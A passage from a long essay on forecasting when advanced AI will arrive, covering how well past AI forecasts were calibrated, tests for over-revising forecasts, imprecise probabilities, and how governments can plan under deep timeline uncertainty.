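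The experts may still disagree about the pace of progress. Pace makes little difference to their growth forecasts partly because they expect AI to have fairly modest effects even if it advances rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, yet the experts forecast growth of only about 4% a year, compared with 2.5% when Karger and colleagues didn't specify a scenario. When such AI arrives would matter far more to someone who expects it to cause explosive growth.

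Doubt about adoption should widen a forecast only if the milestone involves adoption. It should widen a forecast of when AI will make half of all workers unemployable, but mostly not a forecast of when a company will first have a system that could do their jobs. The panel's AGI milestone falls in between, because the system has to be on sale at a capped price but nobody has to buy it.

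## Whether past AI forecasts were too narrow or simply too slow

We can already check many shorter-range AI forecasts against what happened. If the outcomes repeatedly fall outside a forecaster's intervals, the right correction depends on which side they fall on.

Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on many benchmarks, each time with a bell curve whose 80% interval extends about 13 points either side of her median. She could go wrong in two ways.

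| Fault | Results below the interval | Results inside | Results above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her errors average zero but are twice as large as she thinks | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Her errors vary as much as she thinks, but results average 13 points above her median | 0.5% | 49% | 51% |

In both cases, about half the results fall outside her intervals. In the first, she should double the width of the intervals. In the second, she should add 13 points to every median and leave the widths alone. She could instead catch 80% of the results by making the intervals two-thirds wider, but nearly all the remaining misses would still be on the high side.

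Real records are harder to read, because AI results tend to run ahead of forecasts together or fall behind them together.

### Forecasts made in 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have since resolved. Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

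| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY hardly counts as a mistake, so the four results matter more together than separately. Advances in language models lay behind all four, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they had been as closely linked as possible, it would have equaled the chance of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters look badly wrong on either assumption, while the experts could just about have been unlucky.

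The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. Their AI forecasts alone suggest that they should expect faster progress, but because they erred in opposite directions on the two subjects, the combined record suggests wider intervals.

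Open Philanthropy published an analysis that found a similar split within AI. In 2019 it had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Taken together, the outcomes were spread about evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, as they should be if the forecasts are calibrated. But benchmark scores were higher than expected, while computing power and the number of research papers were lower, so the forecasts may have looked well calibrated overall because opposite biases cancelled out.

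Some of these forecasts were also too narrow. When a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. With calibrated forecasts, the outcome would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. About 30% of all the forecasts scored worse than a flat distribution over the permitted range.

### Forecasts for 2025

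The organization AI Digest surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
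| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

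The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score to 24% around the time of the survey. Even so, the median forecaster predicted progress well on two benchmarks, slightly overestimated it on one, and underestimated it on two. Some who explained their low Cybench forecasts thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

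The revenue forecast was the worst miss among the fast-growing measures. The question was partly at fault, because its $4.7 billion starting figure used an August number for OpenAI, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

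This record does not support shifting forecasts in general toward faster progress. It suggests that people who already expect fast progress can forecast benchmarks a year ahead without much bias, though they still underestimated revenue. We can't judge from medians alone whether each person's interval was wide enough.

### The 2026 panel and Todd's scorecard

The members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose AGI dates appeared in the previous section, did worse. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

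Growth in the time horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December requires one doubling every seven months. That is close to the long-run pace since 2019, but much slower than the recent pace. With a doubling every four months, the time horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours. The panel's medians seem to be a sensible extrapolation of the wrong trend, which calls for shifting the forecasts toward faster progress.

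The panel's longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, up from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which is about one doubling every three years. Expecting such a sharp slowdown would require strong reasons, which the experts may have had.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By October he thought his forecast for the 80% time horizon, 6 hours by the end of 2026, was on track. His benchmark forecasts did much worse. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel, but AI scored 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end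 of 2026, and AI had reached 53% a year earlier.

By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests that things they expected within 6 months took 6 to 18 months.

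Progress in mathematics was faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

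Three of Todd's forecasts were within his intervals and two were far too slow. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. The count is less informative than his explanation, which is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. As with the mixture of two curves earlier, the midpoint was an unlikely result under either trend, so he needed an interval wide enough to include both.

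He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He now thinks that, with steady progress, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had treated the first step like going from 10% to 12%.

Todd's evidence covers only 18 months, during which the fast trend held. If progress had slowed in 2025, most of the same forecasts would have been too fast. We can't tell from a single period whether forecasters are always too slow or were all surprised by one event. Forecasters should still move their dates earlier if they were using the old trend, because that trend was wrong. They should also widen their forecasts, because the trend could change again in either direction.

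### Intervals that can't all be right

We can sometimes show that forecast intervals are too narrow before anyone knows the answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers to answer about 30 questions on the state of AI in a few years. For half of them, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

Comparing the ranges in a set of answers like these can reveal poor calibration. Suppose ten people give 90% ranges for a test score, and five say 20 to 40 while the other five say 60 to 80. Any score will fall outside at least five of the ranges, but only one in ten should miss if the ranges are calibrated.

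A pattern like this would show that individuals' ranges were too narrow, whether AI then progressed quickly or slowly. Shifting all the ranges up or down together wouldn't help. The group's combined forecast may still be wide enough, because a mixture of those ten forecasts covers both clusters.

### Who is too slow and who is too fast

The direction of error also depends on whose forecasts one scores. In 2022, AI researchers thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and possibly in 2023. But when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back in 2023 at the 32 milestones that 352 AI scientists had dated about six years earlier, it judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

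Famous predictions tend instead to be too fast. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists this and several similar failures, though a list of failures can't show how common they are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also includes successes. Of its five settled predictions, one came true and four were too fast, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most prominent public predictions, and people rarely get attention for predicting that little will happen.

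The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with events and estimated that actual progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised that estimate to 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

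Recent surveys of broad groups have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, while bold individual predictions have mostly expected progress too soon. A forecaster should therefore correct for the past errors of people who forecast the way she does. In 2021, Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he had corrected, without much of a record to go on, for what he assumed was a bias towards early dates among people who work on AI. He has since moved his median more than twenty years earlier.

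### What short-term accuracy says about decades

A good forecaster of next year's benchmarks may have no special insight into the date of AGI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. Most of those questions weren't about AI, so this is a weak test of AI forecasting. But in the 2025 AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

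This makes sense if people with different timelines expect similar benchmark scores in the near future. A result can favor one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. If a result had a 40% chance under one view and a 35% chance under the other, seeing it would raise the probability of the first view from 50% to only 53%.

The results are more informative where the forecasters disagreed. In the tournament, experts gave the four AI results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as superforecasters did. Together, the results would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but only by a factor of about 2 to 4 if they were really one event. Experts also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The benchmark results are some reason to prefer the experts' figure,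 but they don't show that high scores lead to AGI.

Results on short-range questions also reveal little about how wide a long-range forecast should be. In Open Philanthropy's data, forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those under a year ahead. But over twenty years, a small error in the assumed growth rate can compound into a large one, and the trend has many more chances to break. A forecaster whose one-year intervals are perfectly calibrated could still give far too little weight to such breaks.

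### Testing a forecast by its revisions

We can learn something about a long-range forecast before it resolves by watching how the forecaster revises it. Suppose she gives a probability $p$ to AGI by 2035 and updates it each year. She should sometimes change her mind, but she shouldn't keep making large changes without becoming any more certain.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test. They measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the forecaster is sure either way and highest, at 0.25, when she is at 50%. They measure movement by the square of each revision. For one revision from $p$ to $p'$,

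$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A well-calibrated Bayesian (someone who updates by the rules of probability from a correct starting point) can't predict the direction of her next revision, so $p'$ equals $p$ on average and the right side averages zero. Her average movement therefore equals her average fall in uncertainty.

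For example, the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

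Now suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 10% to 40%, back to 20%, and then to 50%.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.09 | -0.15 | 0.24 |
| 40% to 20% | 0.04 | 0.08 | -0.04 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.09 | -0.09 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.22 | -0.16 | 0.38 |

The forecaster has changed her estimate a lot and ended up less certain than she began. A sensible forecaster can still do this, because the rule holds only on average. If she gives AGI a 10% chance today, her probability can rise to 40% up to a quarter of the time, provided that it drops to zero otherwise. From 40%, it can fall to 20% up to three quarters of the time, and from there rise to 50% up to two fifths of the time. Multiplying these chances shows that a perfect Bayesian could follow this path up to 7.5% of the time, so a test that wrongly rejects Bayesians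 at most 5% of the time cannot reject it.

Augenblick and Rabin's limit for a single path is very loose. If a forecaster starts at 10%, the test can rule out Bayesian updating at the 5% level only if the total movement exceeds 1.64 by the time the question resolves. The movement so far in this example is 0.22. They suggest a stronger test that averages over many revisions, but recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 14 paths like this one. Ideally the paths would also be independent, but AI forecasters mostly moved their dates later together during 2025 and earlier together in early 2026.

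With enough data, the test could help distinguish forecasts that were too narrow from forecasts that were too slow. Suppose a forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme gives some events a 20% chance and others an 80% chance, when they happen 35% and 65% of the time. If each question resolves in a single step, her excess movement averages 0.09 for both kinds of event. A forecaster who is always too slow would also give 20% to events that happen 35% of the time, but she would give 80% to events that happen 95% of the time. Her excess movement averages 0.09 for the first kind and -0.09 for the second, so the two cancel out. Anyone using the test should therefore look at probabilities above and below 50% separately.

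Ordinary forecasters revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts of over 3,000 people on nearly 300 world events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random noise in the reported probabilities would also create excess movement, but they calculate that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain this much.

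### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

AI Futures Project's forecasters have published an unusually full history of their revisions. In that history, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August, around 2030 in November and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. Both reversed direction in AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, moving their medians for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, partly because new models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons.

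A series of forecast dates is even harder to test for overreaction than a series of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, can be likely for some Bayesian. To judge whether a forecaster overreacted, we therefore need to know how uncertain she was. On average, the squared movement in her expected date should equal the fall in the variance of her forecast.

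A rough version of this is possible for Kokotajlo if we treat his medians as expected values and apply the April change to his AGI date too. His revisions between April 2025 and April 2026 were then about 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and -1.5 years, and their squares add up to 5. His interval in early 2026 was about 24 years wide, and even a bell curve of that width has a variance of 88. On average, the squared revisions should add up to about the variance by the time the question resolves, so his revisions so far are small for such a wide forecast.

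His later forecast leaves less room for revision. By August 2026, his interval for the Automated Coder was only about 3 years wide, which corresponds to a variance of about 1.6 years squared. The square of a single 15-month revision would equal that entire variance. If he keeps moving the date by a year or more at a time, that will suggest the August interval was too narrow.

Median forecasts also move later as time passes without AGI. If the chance of AGI arriving in the next month stays the same however long the wait has lasted, each month without AGI moves the median date a month later. That could account for about nine months of the two and a half years that Kokotajlo added to his forecast between April 2025 and January 2026.

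Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to judge. As the first section described, the chance of AGI before 2028 was between 10% and 27% in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast and between 35% and 65% in the November update by Lifland and colleagues. A Bayesian who starts at 10% should reach 65% at most about 15% of the time, because reaching it more often would raise her average forecast above 10%. Even the largest revision these figures allow is therefore unusual but not damning, and some of it comes from the November update's assumption that there will be no deliberate slowdown.

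The reasons for a revision can reveal more than its size. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast two years later, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their timelines model. News about AI would have been an ordinary reason to revise, but having to correct the model shows that the earlier forecast needed to allow for its mistakes, and Lifland had included such an allowance.

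### The fall in Metaculus estimates

Metaculus forecasters have revised their dates far more. One question is about a weaker form of AGI, a single system that can do a set of tasks such as answering exam questions in mathematics and exploring a complex video game. The Decoder reports that the median date was 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to October 2042 and then, in about a year, to January 2026. On Metaculus's question about a stronger form of AGI, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

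The 2020 forecasters may have put AGI too late, or they may have been too sure of their date. Suppose someone in 2020 had a lognormal forecast with a median wait of 50 years for AGI, and by early 2026 she gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. We can calculate how surprising that change would have been for forecasts of different widths.

| Log standard deviation in 2020 | Chance she gave in 2020 to AGI by 2033 | Highest chance that a Bayesian would later raise it to 50% |
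|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% |
| 1.25 | 14% | 28% |

The revision isn't very surprising if the forecast had a log standard deviation of 1.25, about the same relative width as Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026. If the log standard deviation was 0.5, the revision is almost impossible unless the forecast was badly wrong. A wide forecast centered on 2070 could have been a reasonable response to the evidence in 2020, even though later evidence has pointed to much earlier dates.

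The actual fall is also hard to interpret because anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so the median can change when different people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to the evidence. If a forecaster expects to move her date earlier next year, she should move it now. But she can't work out how far to move it by extending the trend. In 2023, a forum user fitted a straight line to the falling Metaculus estimates and found that the predicted date for AGI would meet the current date in October 2025. When the user left out the years before 2022, the two dates met on October 31, 2023. In both October 2023 and October 2025, most forecasters still thought AGI was years away.

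## Whether deep uncertainty fits in a single probability distribution

A forecaster who has allowed for doubts about her model, disagreement among experts and her own past errors still ends up with one distribution, usually a wider one than she started with. Some philosophers think a single distribution is the wrong way to express deep uncertainty, because even a wide one gives an exact probability to every range of dates.

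For example, the forecaster in the first section widened her forecast because she knew so little, and ended up with a 12% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 17% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. She therefore has to say that the long wait is about 1.4 times as likely as the short one, which is a strangely exact claim for someone so uncertain.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

The alternative is to represent her belief by a set of distributions that she finds equally reasonable. Suppose she can't choose among medians from 5 to 12 years or log standard deviations from 0.8 to 1.2, so she keeps every lognormal forecast within those limits. Her probability of arrival within 2 years is then a range from 1% to 22%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability.

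She holds a view only if it is true of every distribution in the set. She thinks arrival within 2 years is less likely than not, because the highest probability any of them gives it is 22%. But she has no view on whether it is more likely than a wait of over 25 years, because some of her distributions favor one and some the other. A mixture of the distributions would reduce the range to a single figure, perhaps 10%, but she has no basis for choosing the weights it requires.

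The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise probabilities in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). One of his examples is a coin whose bias could be anything. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the possible biases must consider every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, equally likely. She therefore gives fewer than 17 heads a chance of 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that knowing nothing about a coin could justify such a specific comparison.

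Defenders of single distributions can answer that such distributions already distinguish ignorance from knowledge. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the possible biases of an unknown coin gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss, as she would for a coin she knew to be fair. But after one head, she raises the chance to 67% for the unknown coin and leaves it at 50% for the fair one. This answer is good but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why 67% is the right figure when a different spread over the biases would have given another.

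Sets of distributions have their own problem. A forecaster has to rule out some distributions at the start, because with a very large set she can hardly learn from evidence. Suppose her probability of superexponential growth could be anything from 1% to 99%, and she sees evidence that is three times as likely if growth is superexponential. Her range becomes 3% to 99.7%. If she had started with 20% to 80%, the same evidence would have moved her range to between 43% and 92%.

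Imprecise forecasts, which use a set of probability distributions instead of one, are also harder to score. Each distribution in the set gets its own logarithmic score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no ordinary numerical score can reward honest reporting of a set the way strictly proper scoring rules reward honest reporting of a single distribution.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that imprecise probabilities permit foolish choices. His example, adapted here to AI timelines, is someone who is offered two bets on a milestone, one right after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming.

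| | Milestone arrives before 2030 | Milestone doesn't arrive before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Anyone who refuses both bets gives up a guaranteed $5. A forecaster with a single probability $p$ never refuses both. The first bet is worth $15 - 25p$ dollars to her on average, so she takes it if $p$ is below 60%. The second is worth $25p - 10$, so she takes it if $p$ is above 40%. Every $p$ meets at least one of these conditions.

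Now suppose her probability is anything from 20% to 70%. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others. If she may refuse any such bet, she may refuse the first and then the second.

One reply is that she should evaluate plans for both bets together. Accepting both leaves her $5 better off than refusing both, whatever the probability, so she should rule out refusing both from the start. Elga objects that once she has refused the first bet, the second is the same bet it would have been if she had never been offered the first. If she cares only about money, it is hard to see why refusing the first should oblige her to accept the second.

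Another reply is to add a rule for acting when the probabilities in her set disagree. If she uses the midpoint of her range, 45%, she accepts both bets. But then she bets exactly as someone with a single probability of 45% would, and it becomes less clear what the rest of the range is for. If she follows a more cautious rule and judges each bet by its lowest expected value across the range, she refuses both.

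Judging whole plans seems the better reply, at least for governments and other institutions that can decide on several measures together. They also have good reason to, since they can easily fall into Elga's trap. A government might refuse to fund an emergency plan because AI could be decades away, then refuse to fund an institution that would take years to develop because AI could arrive next year. Each refusal is defensible alone, but together they leave the government unprepared for either case.

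### A critic of the AI 2027 forecasts

In online exchanges about *AI 2027* during 2025 and 2026, a critic argued that beliefs about timelines should be imprecise and not merely uncertain. Suppose a modeler has weighed the reasons for setting the median of some input at 40 or at 50 and can't favor either. The critic would keep both values, and everything between them, and report the resulting range of forecasts instead of widening a single distribution.

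The critic still thought there was good reason to prefer 2030 to 2060 as a median date for AGI, because AI was progressing too fast for 2060 to be reasonable. The critic trusted this intuition only because it drew on long familiarity with timelines research, and would not have trusted a newcomer's vague feeling that 2060 was too late.

Defenders of the forecasts agreed that nobody could determine the inputs precisely, but they valued numerical models because these give people a framework to argue about and make the reasoning more transparent than words would. The critic answered that a range is also numerical, and that people who hold imprecise beliefs but publish exact distributions risk misleading readers. When someone pointed out that forecasters had done fairly well on increasingly unprecedented events, the critic replied that this showed only that people can forecast some things with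 some precision. It is unclear how far that ability extends to AGI.

The critic is right that published distributions don't show how many inputs were close to arbitrary. But the same objection applies to the ends of a range. A modeler who can't choose between 40 and 50 probably can't say why her range stops at 50 and not at 52. The critic admitted having no exact rule for how much precision is too much.

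The AI Futures Project publishes something close to an imprecise forecast, because it reports each forecaster's estimate separately. In August 2026, its forecasters put the chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 at 50%, 60% and almost 90%. Readers learn more from those three numbers than from their average of about two-thirds.

### When a range of probabilities is enough to decide

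Suppose a government can pay $C$ to prepare for a milestone, and the preparation would prevent a loss of $L$ if the milestone arrives before some deadline. If the chance of that is $p$, preparing saves $pL$ on average, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose also that credible forecasts of $p$ run from 10% to 35%, that a forecaster who insists on one number says 22%, and that the loss would be $100 billion. The table gives the average net benefit of preparing, in billions of dollars.

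| Cost of preparing | Cost divided by loss | Benefit if $p$ is 10% | Benefit if $p$ is 22% | Benefit if $p$ is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 5% | +5 | +17 | +30 |
| $20 billion | 20% | -10 | +2 | +15 |
| $40 billion | 40% | -30 | -18 | -5 |

If preparing costs $5 billion, it pays at every probability in the range, and if it costs $40 billion, it pays at none, so in either case the government needn't find out which forecaster is right. At $20 billion, preparing pays at some probabilities in the range but not at others. The single forecast of 22% favors preparing at that cost, but by only $2 billion. A forecast of 19% would have favored doing nothing, and few people could honestly claim to tell 19% from 22% on a question like this.

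The government must still either prepare or not. It could pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best choice for the true probability. If preparing costs $20 billion, the regret could be as much as $10 billion for preparing and $15 billion for not preparing, so the government should prepare. In a two-way choice like this one, the rule always gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range, here 22.5%. The imprecise forecaster therefore does what the precise one does, though she knows the decision was close.

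That knowledge is useful if it makes her look for other options. Suppose a smaller program costs $5 billion and prevents 60% of the loss. Its net benefit is $1 billion if $p$ is 10% and $16 billion if $p$ is 35%. Throughout that range, it is better than both doing nothing and the full program, which is the better choice only if $p$ is above 37.5%. The forecaster with the single figure of 22% would also choose the smaller program, but her original calculation gave her less reason to look for it.

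People with very different forecasts can still agree on some of what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from late November, Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss whether AI will speed up its own development so much that it soon surpasses every human expert. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. According to the host, they agree that either probability is high enough that society needs a workable plan. They agree less about drastic measures. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, though his lower probability may not be the only reason.

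Other estimates fall between theirs. The researcher Paul Christiano told the same host, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that without a slowdown there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. His estimate isn't directly comparable with theirs because it covers a different event over a shorter period. But if a step is worth taking at a probability of 10%, it is also worth taking at any of these figures.

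### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a general method for planning under deep uncertainty, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It starts with a plan and searches for the conditions in which that plan would fail, whereas conventional analysis starts with probabilities and works out the best plan for them.

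Analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, the available actions and the main uncertainties. The analysts then use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without yet deciding how likely each one is. Next they look for what the failures have in common. The decision-makers learn from this which few uncertainties matter for their plan, and they can change the plan to deal with those and test it again.

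RAND researchers tested a Southern California water agency's plan against a range of possible futures, since the future climate was uncertain. The plan did badly mainly in futures that combined less rain, less water soaking into the ground and larger cuts to imported supplies. The agency didn't need an agreed climate forecast to see which conditions to watch for and what it could do if they appeared.

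This method still requires some judgment about probabilities. Almost any plan fails in some imaginable future, and a plan that works everywhere may be far too expensive, so decision-makers have to judge whether the bad futures are likely enough to justify the expense of guarding against them. The method makes that judgment easier by showing how likely those futures would have to be. In the last example this was 20%, and it is usually easier to say whether a probability is above or below 20% than to say what it is. The analysts also choose which futures to include, and they can leave out the one that happens.

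### RAND's advice on AI

In the RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues apply similar thinking to timelines, advising governments to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to optimize for a predicted date. They recommend preparing for an early arrival of AGI the way defense planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also ask forecasters to say how a timeline would change under different policies, since an official who is given only a 20% chance of some event can't tell whether she can do anything about it.

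The review separates policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems are useful on any timeline. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if advanced AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives later.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, before companies release them, and should be planned around the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments have to set up the programs beforehand, because that takes years of legislation and administration.

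For security, the review argues that being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building evaluation systems too soon. In the formula above, $L$ is much larger than $C$, so even a small probability justifies preparing. The review also gives the best objection to this reasoning, that it can justify almost any spending if one imagines a large enough catastrophe. The remedy is to include all the downsides of preparing in $C$, including those of badly designed rules, which can favor large companies over new ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost.

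The review recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. But the review also warns against tying a fixed response to such thresholds, because people disagree about what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. These recommendations are compatible if a trigger requires officials to review their plans without dictating the outcome.

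A reassessment helps only if enough time remains to act on it. At the pace METR reported in November, the time horizon of the best public systems will grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in under six months. That would only partly satisfy the first trigger, since the time horizon covers only tasks with checkable answers. Work on an unemployment program that takes years to set up can't wait for a signal that may be a few months away. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and they take this as a reason to begin at once.

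### What Ord thinks people should do

Ord argues for broad timelines because experts continue to disagree, and in the Forethought essay he warns officials not to treat this uncertainty as permission to assume whichever credible date they like best. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be possible.

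He develops the volcano example in the podcast interview that Wiblin summarizes. If an eruption could come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, since it has no time to build defenses. But if the eruption could also be ten years off, the town should start on earthworks to divert the lava as well, because neither measure can replace the other.

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge against AI arriving early by putting more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI safety hedge enough, and may even be betting on early arrival. A commenter on the Forethought essay disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than keeping AI under human control assumes there will be time to use the results, and that almost none of it addresses how to solve those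 problems if there isn't.

Ord also defends slow projects such as books, doctorates, new organizations and new fields of research. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. Since he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In the interview he concedes that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value this way, but says that one with ten times the impact of the alternatives would still be well worth doing. He thinks people give up such projects partly because they imagine feeling foolish if AI arrived first. In his view, that feeling is a poor guide to whether the project was a good bet.

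He thinks the community as a whole should make sure somebody is working on each plausible case, but he doesn't expect each person to hedge against every date. Someone who can do useful work now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it.

### Why a broad forecast doesn't settle priorities

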